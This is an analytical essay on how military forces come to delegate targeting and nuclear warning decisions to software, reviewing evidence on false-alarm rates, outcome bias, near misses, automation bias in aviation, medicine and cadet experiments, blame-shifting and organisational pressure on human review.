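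A hypothetical warning system checks for incoming missiles every hour, or 8,760 times a year. It gives a false alarm once per million checks. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. On average, it therefore produces 0.00876 false alarms a year, or about one every 114 years, and 0.00099 real ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00876), or about 10 per cent. Despite the low error rate, there are about nine false alarms for every real one because attacks are so rare compared with checks.

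Trials could hardly establish even that false-alarm rate. By the rule of three, it would take 3 million hourly checks without a false alarm, or about 340 years. For half of all alarms to be real, the system could give only one false alarm in about 9 million checks, and showing this in trials would take about 3,000 years. For 99 per cent of alarms to be real, the trials would take about 300,000 years.

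Detection is even harder to test. Showing that the system catches at least 99 per cent of attacks would take about 300 real attacks, all of them detected. Engineers have to use simulated attacks instead, which include only the kinds of attack somebody thought to simulate.

A second sensor helps enormously if its faults are independent of the first sensor's. Two such sensors would both give a false alarm in the same hour only once in a trillion checks. But if one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, an alarm from the pair is real only slightly more than half the time. Again, it would take a great many quiet years to learn whether the sensors share such causes.

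The result also depends on the assumed chance of attack. If a severe crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 per day, the same alarm from the single sensor would be real about 98 per cent of the time. An officer therefore has to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and the sensor's record cannot be used to estimate that.

### From conventional strikes to nuclear decisions

Results from conventional wars fill little of this gap, though some of the evidence carries over. Software that reliably finds conventional missile launchers in satellite images will probably find nuclear launchers too, if they look similar and their owners hide them in similar ways.

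The accuracy of the software's flags will not carry over from one setting to another if real targets are much rarer in the new one. In a bombing campaign, analysts point the software at places where they expect to find something. Suppose half the objects it examines are real targets, and it detects 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Then 99 per cent of its flags are correct. If only one object in 100,000 is a real target, the same software with the same error rates produces only about one correct flag in every 1,000. An officer who had learned to trust it in the bombing campaign would then be badly misled.

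People can also correct mistakes during a conventional war. After a bad strike, staff can repair a database or suspend a system while the campaign continues. They could also fix a nuclear warning system after a false alarm that nobody acted on, but a mistaken launch might kill millions before anyone found the fault. Finally, a record of hitting the chosen targets has little bearing on whether a leader should retaliate at all.

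### How people judge lucky decisions

These limits matter more because people often fail to discount good luck when they judge a decision, as Baron and Hershey found in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The gap averaged 0.70 across seven matched pairs of cases. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias.

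The fifth experiment is the closest to delegation. The researchers asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would twice choose a deck of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card would win nothing. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix. The classmate drew from one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. The students said before and after hearing the results whether they would let the classmate make the next two choices, at prices from being paid $5 to paying $5.

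| First deck and result | More willing to hand over the choice | Less willing | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mystery deck, won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Winning with a red card from the mystery deck is a reason to draw from that deck again, so switching decks was the worse choice for a classmate who had just won and a sensible one for a classmate who had just lost. The students nevertheless became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser.

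This is only modest evidence that success leads to delegation. The delegate was an imaginary classmate rather than a machine, the stakes were small, and 67 of the 111 students did not change their answers. Losing had about as much effect as winning. If officers behave like these students, they will delegate more decisions after a good campaign and fewer after a bad one.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations for a physician's decision and 0.77 for a patient's. This was larger than in 1988, but the designs differ, so the two studies are hard to compare. Neither had a group that never learned the outcome, so they cannot show whether success raises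 people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it. The card experiment measured a starting point, but nobody seems to have repeated it. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the 1988 paper's entry in an atlas of replications, lists only the study by Aiyer and colleagues.

People make a similar mistake about their own luck. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed coin tosses and then bet, for up to $8, on how many of the next five they would get right. In three experiments, those who had guessed well early on took riskier bets. Another experiment, which used a cruder yes-or-no measure of risk-taking, found no effect.

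Employers may reward such luck. Respondents in *Bold or reckless* compared an employee who took a risk and succeeded with one who avoided it, and on average gave the risk-taker a 79 per cent chance of being the one promoted. A commander who skips a check without causing harm might also be more likely to be promoted.

### Near misses that pass for successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure or failed. Participants rated managers who escaped by luck similarly to those who succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from those who failed. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people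 who did not. Those who knew felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If officers react the same way, teaching them the correct statistics may not be enough to prevent this.

Experts also seem to take false reassurance from near misses. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which, after a near miss, both members of the public and professional risk experts bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

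The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains that people become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a reviewer removes a school from a target list an hour before the strike. Her commander can conclude that the checks work, or that the software proposes schools as targets. Both are true, but the first conclusion makes it easier to give the software more authority.

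Field evidence is less consistent than the experiments. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a paper on farm safety among Irish students, cites some studies in which farmers grew more cautious after a close call and others in which they grew less cautious. Dillon also cites research on South Carolina, where many people evacuated unnecessarily before Hurricane Bertha in 1996. The research found no evidence that this false alarm made them ignore the warnings for Hurricane Fran later that year.

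### When success is good enough

The experiments on outcome bias have an important limitation here. Baron and Hershey told people everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. A commander can learn from a new system's outcomes because its error rate is unknown, like the mix of cards in the mystery deck. Someone who thinks every mix is equally likely should raise their estimate of the share of red cards from a half to two thirds after drawing one red card. Similarly, an officer is right to trust software more after 1,000 good strikes, provided that somebody checked the strikes.

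People make mistakes too, and the software only has to do better than they do. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that hurried staff misidentify one target in 100. Then 300 independent trials without an error are enough to show that the software's error rate is probably lower. After 1,000 such trials, the upper bound on its error rate implies 39 errors in 13,000 strikes, compared with 130 for the staff. A commander who kept relying on the staff until the software was nearly perfect would be accepting at least 91 extra wrong strikes, some of which would kill people.

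This argument holds best for decisions that come up often and in steady conditions, and where someone soon learns the right answer. Shooting down mortar rounds is a good example, since engineers can fire hundreds of test rounds at a gun like C-RAM. Terminal guidance on drones is another, because the pilot still picks the target and testers can reproduce the jamming. As long as people don't drop their other checks because of it, software that compares target coordinates with public maps needs even less proof, since a mistaken warning takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time.

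A run of successes proves less about software that proposes buildings to bomb. It could still be good evidence if independent investigators examined a random sample of those strikes, including ones that drew no complaints, and a random sample of strikes on targets that people had chosen. The published figures from Iran, Gaza and Ukraine include no such comparison. Software that names individuals as militants, as Lavender reportedly did, is even harder to test, because investigators may never learn whether a dead man was a militant. The 90 per cent accuracy that Israeli officers reported measured how often Lavender agreed with intelligence staff, who could also be wrong.

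Automated systems have no run of results in nuclear warning and launch that could show they are reliable. An advocate of automation could fairly reply that people have no adequate record either. Sixty years without a mistaken launch, counted as sixty independent trials, are compatible with a risk of up to 5 per cent a year. Because governments can't prove that people make fewer errors, they have to defend human control of nuclear weapons by what a person can do when an alarm sounds, such as asking whether an attack makes any political sense and waiting for evidence from a different kind of sensor.

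## Why people defer to machines, and when they do not

A person who can question an alarm makes a system safer only if they do question it. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether people question machines, first in aviation and later in medicine, and they have recently begun testing military cadets and officers. People follow machines that are wrong and ignore machines that are right, sometimes within the same experiment. The link between success and delegation depends on which of these mistakes becomes more common as a machine builds up a good record.

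### Two forms of automation bias, and its opposite

Automation bias leads people into commission errors, in which they act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer makes a commission error by approving a strike on a school because software listed it as a barracks, and an omission error by overlooking the playground in a satellite image because the software flagged nothing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error when people used software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. They acted on incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged. When the alerts were correct, people made far fewer errors.

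Omission errors could undermine the map-checking software that targeting specialists proposed after the Minab strike. Once the software has caught a few mistakes, staff may start to treat every unflagged target as cleared. Doctors seem to have this problem already. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are reportedly most likely to stop looking for further evidence when a machine advises that a case is normal.

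Algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from an algorithm, often follows a visible mistake. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that people tend to trust reliable systems but that failures, particularly the first, can significantly erode that trust. A strike like the one on Minab could therefore undo much of the confidence built by a thousand good strikes, at least among officers who heard about it and blamed the software.

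### What a good record does to checking

People made significantly more automation-bias errors, such as failing to catch a machine's mistakes, with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low. This finding comes from *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies in which people worked with automation they could have checked. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes the finding and concludes that higher accuracy makes the bias more likely. The comparison supports a slightly narrower claim, that people stay more alert when they regularly see that a machine can fail.

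An unbroken record would have this effect because checking takes effort, and someone whose last 500 checks found nothing has little reason to put much into the next one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are near the end of a shift. All three conditions are likely in a targeting cell in the first days of a war.

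Lyell and Coiera also warn that the literature is fragmented and that few studies tested the bias for statistical significance against a control group. The studies they reviewed date from 2015 or earlier, so they cover alarms and simple decision aids rather than systems like Maven.

Staff who are more biased towards trusting a program can still make fewer mistakes if the program is more accurate. Suppose one program is wrong in 1 per cent of its recommendations and its trusting staff catch only a fifth of those errors, while another is wrong in 10 per cent and its wary staff catch four fifths. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 8 errors get past the trusting staff and 20 get past the wary ones. But a long run of successes leaves people badly prepared for a change in conditions. If the first program is used in a new war where it is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and its staff still catch only a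 fifth of the errors, 80 get through.

An experiment with mammograms shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong.

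This looks like a short version of the suspected chain, with ten successes followed by misplaced trust. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so nobody can tell whether a group without them would have been more careful. The radiologists may simply have assumed that a new AI product would be good.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that other radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlapped. Radiologists can thus over-rely on AI in one experiment and under-rely on it in another, so it is risky to assume that officers will always do one or the other.

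### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. It asked 9,000 adults, rather than soldiers, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

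People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

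The advice was right in about half the rounds, whatever the person had answered, so it should have contradicted them about half the time. People with a middling background switched answers in 25 per cent of rounds, or roughly half of all disagreements, and experts switched in about a third of disagreements. The curve doesn't show whether they were wrong to switch, because it counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong equally. In the practice rounds people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has passed extensive tests.

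The curve also compares different people at one moment, so it does not show that an officer who learns more about AI will first trust it too much and later become careful.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main results use only the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide.

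| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The second and third rows give the same behaviour as shares of different totals. Each of the 236 cadets played five easy rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 520 rounds with advice. The published total is 516, so the 3.9 per cent must be a share of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The modelled figure leaves those rounds out, so it better shows how often cadets followed the AI when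 it was wrong, which was about one time in twelve.

The bottom row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues describe it as algorithm aversion, found it equally common in both groups, and concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. But if the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets who scored 77 per cent in practice seem unlikely to have rejected nearly all the correct advice they received. The figure probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's, leaving nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence that cadets are averse to algorithms.

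The cadets' advantage when the advice was wrong is more solid, though its cause is unclear. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were better at the task. The statistical model adjusted for both differences, and for age, sex and trust in AI. None of these factors had a significant effect, but being at West Point still did. The lack of a significant effect from knowledge of AI counts somewhat against the earlier curve as an explanation. West Point's training in decision-making may have helped. The academy may also admit more careful people, or cadets may take a military task more seriously than members of the public filling in an online survey.

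The two surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and chatbots became popular in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft from their shape requires no knowledge of AI, which is true, but attitudes to AI advice could still have shifted. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted took part. The participants were students answering questions for a tiny amount of course credit, without fatigue, noise or an enemy. The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants could correct their answers only after receiving advice.

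The experiment's main gap on the question of success is that participants got feedback only in the practice rounds, before they received any advice, so they could not watch the AI do well and then relax. They only read a description of how thoroughly it had been tested. Cadets responded strongly to this description, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good judgment, and it would be in an army that tests its software honestly. In the experiment, however, the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets were relying on reputation alone. A targeting system will have a very good reputation after a successful war, whether or not anybody has examined its strikes.

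Even unbiased staff can make errors if they follow procedures that put too much trust in a system. Kahn and colleagues suspect something like this happened in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to review the names Lavender generated were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

### What officers say would earn their trust

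More senior officers trust AI less readily than the worry about automation bias suggests. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Nearly a hundred answered, according to Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute. Each officer rated nine hypothetical AI systems on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. The systems varied randomly in nine features, including autonomy and precision.

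The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal work such as collecting intelligence, when people supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. Their trust fell sharply for systems that would carry out lethal strikes on their own. They also preferred systems that complied with international law, even if a rival such as China or Russia was adopting similar ones. Lushenko takes this as evidence against scholars' claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

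Officers also gave higher ratings to systems that contributed more to the mission, protected friendly troops and harmed fewer civilians. This supports the link between battlefield results and confidence, at least in officers' ratings. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" for strikes without a human who could be held accountable. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time would make 650 mistakes in 13,000 strikes.

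A month later Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentified more targets if it contributed most to the mission. If these attitudes last, the officers who command in twenty years will be more willing than today's to delegate decisions to successful systems. But the cadets may become more cautious with experience, as the senior officers may have.

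Both groups were giving opinions on hypothetical machines. Lushenko calls his war college group a convenience sample, which does not represent the American military. He also notes that people sometimes trust a machine because they see others using it, and that this pressure is probably strong in armed forces, where leaders set the example. If so, an officer's private doubts would matter less than what the commander appears to believe.

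### When advice changes decisions and when it doesn't

Trainee officers in Australia almost completely ignored advice from an AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 81 of them played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol. They watched short films in which a stranger appeared with a rifle, handgun, phone or camera, and chose whether to shoot. Some films had correct or incorrect labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and others had no labels.

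Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The trainees did need help, since in one set of films they made the right decision much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A study of 81 people could miss a modest effect, and the researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some of them to ignore the labels. The researchers also suggest that people prefer to rely on what they see themselves.

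An AI's advice did influence military cadets in a similar role when the decision was morally difficult. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), they played drone operators deciding whether to attack when enemies were present but civilians might be harmed. They worked without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, or with a cautious one.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, allowed more time for trust to develop. Sixty-two American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command post, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. They then chose, on a five-point scale, how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, 49 per cent of the cadets with the robot and 48 per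 cent of those with the person changed their answer. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer did so again.

Three months of working together did not make the robot more persuasive than a human colleague. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Even so, the near-identical figures suggest that the cadets were responding to advice in general and not to anything special about machines.

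The Australian results probably differ from the other two because of how easily people could check the advice. The trainee gunners could look at the stranger's hands, but nobody can look up how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth. Lyell and Coiera found the same pattern in their review, where automation bias appeared mostly in diagnostic tasks where the machine's answer was hard to verify. On this reasoning, a drone pilot who can see a tank on the screen will be fairly resistant to a wrong label, while an analyst given a list of a thousand buildings, each scored using data from many sensors, will not be.

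Language models may make checking even harder, because a fluent answer can sound more certain than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias, following a language model's wrong advice in their diagnoses.

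### Delegating the blame

People may also hand decisions to a machine because doing so makes them feel less responsible, whether or not the machine has performed well. The cadets who played drone operators reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, even the cautious one. But a less direct measure of how much they felt in control of their actions rose in the morally difficult cases.

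Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a drone strike killed civilians by mistake, the more autonomous the drone was, the less respondents blamed its operator. The drone's autonomy had little effect on how reliable they thought it was. An operator who worries about blame therefore has a reason to prefer a more autonomous drone even if it performs no better. The surveys do not show whether the blame disappears or moves to the commander who chose the drone.

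Experiments with money show people acting on this incentive. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did so gave away significantly less. Generous people were more likely to use the AI, apparently because being selfish in person would have bothered them more. Scientific American reports that a related study in Nature, with thousands of participants, found that people cheat more when they delegate a task to AI, especially if their instructions don't have to mention cheating. A commander who asks a system for more targets, without saying how certain they should be, is in a somewhat similar position. But keeping a few extra dollars is far less serious than killing someone, and soldiers answer to a chain of command, which the participants did not.

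Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that AI can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders experience violence as something a procedure approved. He thinks this would be a failure of command, not an effect of the technology. A U.S. Navy captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, and armed forces can make commanders responsible for software in the same way. Filler adds that digital records of what a system recommended could make it easier to hold commanders to account. He also doubts that distance always numbs people, because drone operators who watch their targets for a long time often find the experience intimate and disturbing. An analyst who only approves entries on a list, however, has no such contact with the people concerned.

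A commander who delegates to avoid blame does not need a successful system. A mediocre one would do if it looked official enough to share responsibility with. Delegation after a war could therefore be explained by the system's success or by the wish to avoid blame. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which, because a commander who wants to avoid blame will probably cite the system's successes as the reason for using it.

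### Two shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification failed, and the crews followed an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. Researchers often cite these accidents as examples of automation bias. The crews did rely on the machine too much, but they were at least partly doing what their organisation had taught them.

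In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. That explanation may be too simple, because a frightened crew could have made the same mistake by misreading or overlooking what the system showed, without distrusting it.

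In both accidents, the crews accepted the information that pointed to a threat. It came from the machine in 2003, when the crew trusted the machine too much, and from people in 1988, when the crew trusted the machine too little. Romeo and Conti note that automation bias interacts with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, so that people rely too much on systems whose output matches their beliefs and too little on systems whose output might correct them. Two accidents can't establish this pattern, but it would explain why the same crew might trust a machine that reports an attack and doubt one that reports an airliner. If the pattern holds, a machine's good record would increase commanders' trust most when its output matches what they already expect.

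### Which remedies have evidence behind them

An older review of medical software by Kate Goddard and colleagues listed several ways to reduce automation bias, including training users, stressing that they are accountable, showing the system's confidence level, and offering information instead of a recommendation (abstract reprinted in Ethical Psychology, 2026). Later experiments support some of these better than others.

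The West Point results are the best military evidence for training, but people weren't assigned to the academy at random, so the results don't prove that its training caused the difference. Professional experience gives only partial protection, as the very experienced radiologists showed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that the design of the controls contributes to bias even in highly trained pilots. Warning people that a machine can be wrong may keep them from accepting its errors but also lead them to reject correct output. This may be why the Australian trainees ignored correct labels after the researchers told them that labels could be wrong.

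There is only poor evidence that telling people they are accountable works, though it is easy and popular. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs made no difference, but showing them ratings on separate factors instead of one overall score did help. This suggests that targeting software would protect people better if it showed the age of the image, the source of the identification and the date of the last check, rather than a ranking and a reminder that a human makes the final decision.

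Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell people how confident a machine is in its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, and seeing the automation's confidence did not make them more accurate, faster or more trusting. Earlier experiments with graded alarms had found a benefit, possibly because participants also had a second task and less opportunity to check the advice. A confidence figure also helps only if it is accurate, and the West Point cadets readily believed a meaningless description of testing.

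The title of the uncrewed-vehicle study credits transparency instead, but in a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. They also found that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

The remaining option is to force people to check for themselves, which Romeo and Conti consider the most promising approach. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, also found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the remedies tested by 2017, including ones aimed at verification, had little success. Another method is to have people record their own answer before they see the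 machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants did this in every round, and cadets still switched to the AI's answer about 8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the method helped.

Independent checks also take up the time that the software saves. If an analyst needed half an hour to examine each target from scratch, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or just over two days for twenty people working twelve-hour shifts. That delay would not justify skipping the checks on a list that planners had weeks to prepare, as in Iran, but it is a real obstacle for targets that appear during the fighting. An armed force could check a random sample of those targets and plant known errors among them to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention.

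Software can help people even when they check its output imperfectly. BrainFacts describes a study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, although automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from their study of radiologists. They argue that unless people can learn to combine AI predictions with their own knowledge, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. Applied to weapons, this would be an argument against keeping a human in the loop, since a person who adds nothing to the machine's answer only delays the decision. It would also be an argument against giving the machine any case that depends on context it doesn't have. But someone would have to sort the cases first, and an outdated database entry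 that misleads the machine would also mislead that person.

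## How organisations shift decisions to machines

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the software too much, or may have hundreds more targets waiting. Commanders and budget planners decide how many people review targets, how quickly they must work and how many targets the force should hit in a day. An armed force can delegate a great deal to software through these decisions, even if all its officers are wary of it.

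### From a faster tool to a thinner review

When a new tool raises output, as Maven did for the 18th Airborne Corps, the organisation adjusts its staff and deadlines to the new pace. A cell of 20 people that matches one of 2,000 appeals to any force short of staff. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* urges the Pentagon to spread the corps's methods. It also recommends sending teams to the regional commands to support data and evaluation, work that a small cell can't easily do for itself.

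A smaller cell also loses some of its informal checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* relays the argument that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another as they work. AI may consider the same factors, but people can hardly find out how it reached its answer.

Once software proposes targets faster than people can examine them, human review becomes the bottleneck. Suppose 20 reviewers, a number invented for illustration, are on duty at all times. They have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes a day. The first three rows of the table use the approximate pace of the American campaign against Iran, and the last row assumes five times the pace of the campaign's first day.

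| Targets a day | Person-minutes per target with 20 on duty | Reviewers on duty needed for 30 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 (later weeks) | 96 | 7 |
| 460 (average of first twelve days) | 63 | 10 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 29 | 21 |
| 5,000 (imagined) | under 6 | 105 |

If an analyst and a lawyer both examine every target, each has less than three minutes at 5,000 targets a day. Keeping 20 people on duty at all hours takes at least 40 people working twelve-hour shifts, so a cell with 20 people in total has only half as much time per target.

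If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 20 reviewers can finish 960 a day. When 1,000 targets arrive daily, the backlog grows by 40 a day, which a commander might tolerate for a week. When 5,000 arrive, it grows by 4,040. The commander can then find more reviewers, strike fewer targets or shorten the check. Trained reviewers are scarce in wartime, and striking fewer targets would waste the new tool, so the commander will be tempted to shorten the check. At the 20 seconds per target that one Israeli officer described, the same 20 reviewers could approve 86,400 targets a day.

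By then the written procedure may still require a full check that nobody has time to do. The organisation could add enough staff to follow it again, but rewriting the procedure to match what the cell already does is cheaper.

This shift is not inevitable. In the later weeks of the Iran war, 20 reviewers would have had more than an hour and a half per target, and much of the first day's target list was ready before the war began.

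### How a lower standard becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organisation can relax its standards without anyone deciding to be reckless. Her example was the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the damaged ring still had a safety margin and that a second ring provided a backup, and accepted the risk. When later flights returned with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

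The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning deviance from the organisation's own earlier standard. It comes to seem normal because each step is small, someone has analysed and approved it, and nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, and years of pressure on budgets and schedules had already shaped what they considered reasonable. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the calculation behind the rule of three,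 this record is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12 per cent per flight.

In a targeting cell, normalisation might begin with a rule that every target needs an image less than a month old. During a busy week, the commander accepts two-month-old images of buildings that rarely change. No strike goes visibly wrong, so two months becomes the usual limit, and the next exception goes beyond that. This can happen without any special trust in software, but software adds to the pressure by increasing the number of targets that need images.

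The commanders who bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike may have been part of such a pattern, but one hurried decision does not prove it. Showing a pattern would require records of earlier operations in which commanders bypassed similar warnings without consequences. Vaughan's case also has a selection problem, because researchers study relaxed standards that ended in disaster. Organisations sometimes relax standards that were too strict, and then there is no accident to investigate.

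### Flaws that arrive with the software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, looks for the causes of accidents much earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that officials often fix a system's requirements at the start and contractors then build to them for years, with too little feedback from its future users. Confusing displays and controls can remain in the system until a crew has to use them under stress. By then they are slow and expensive to change, so the military trains people to work around them.

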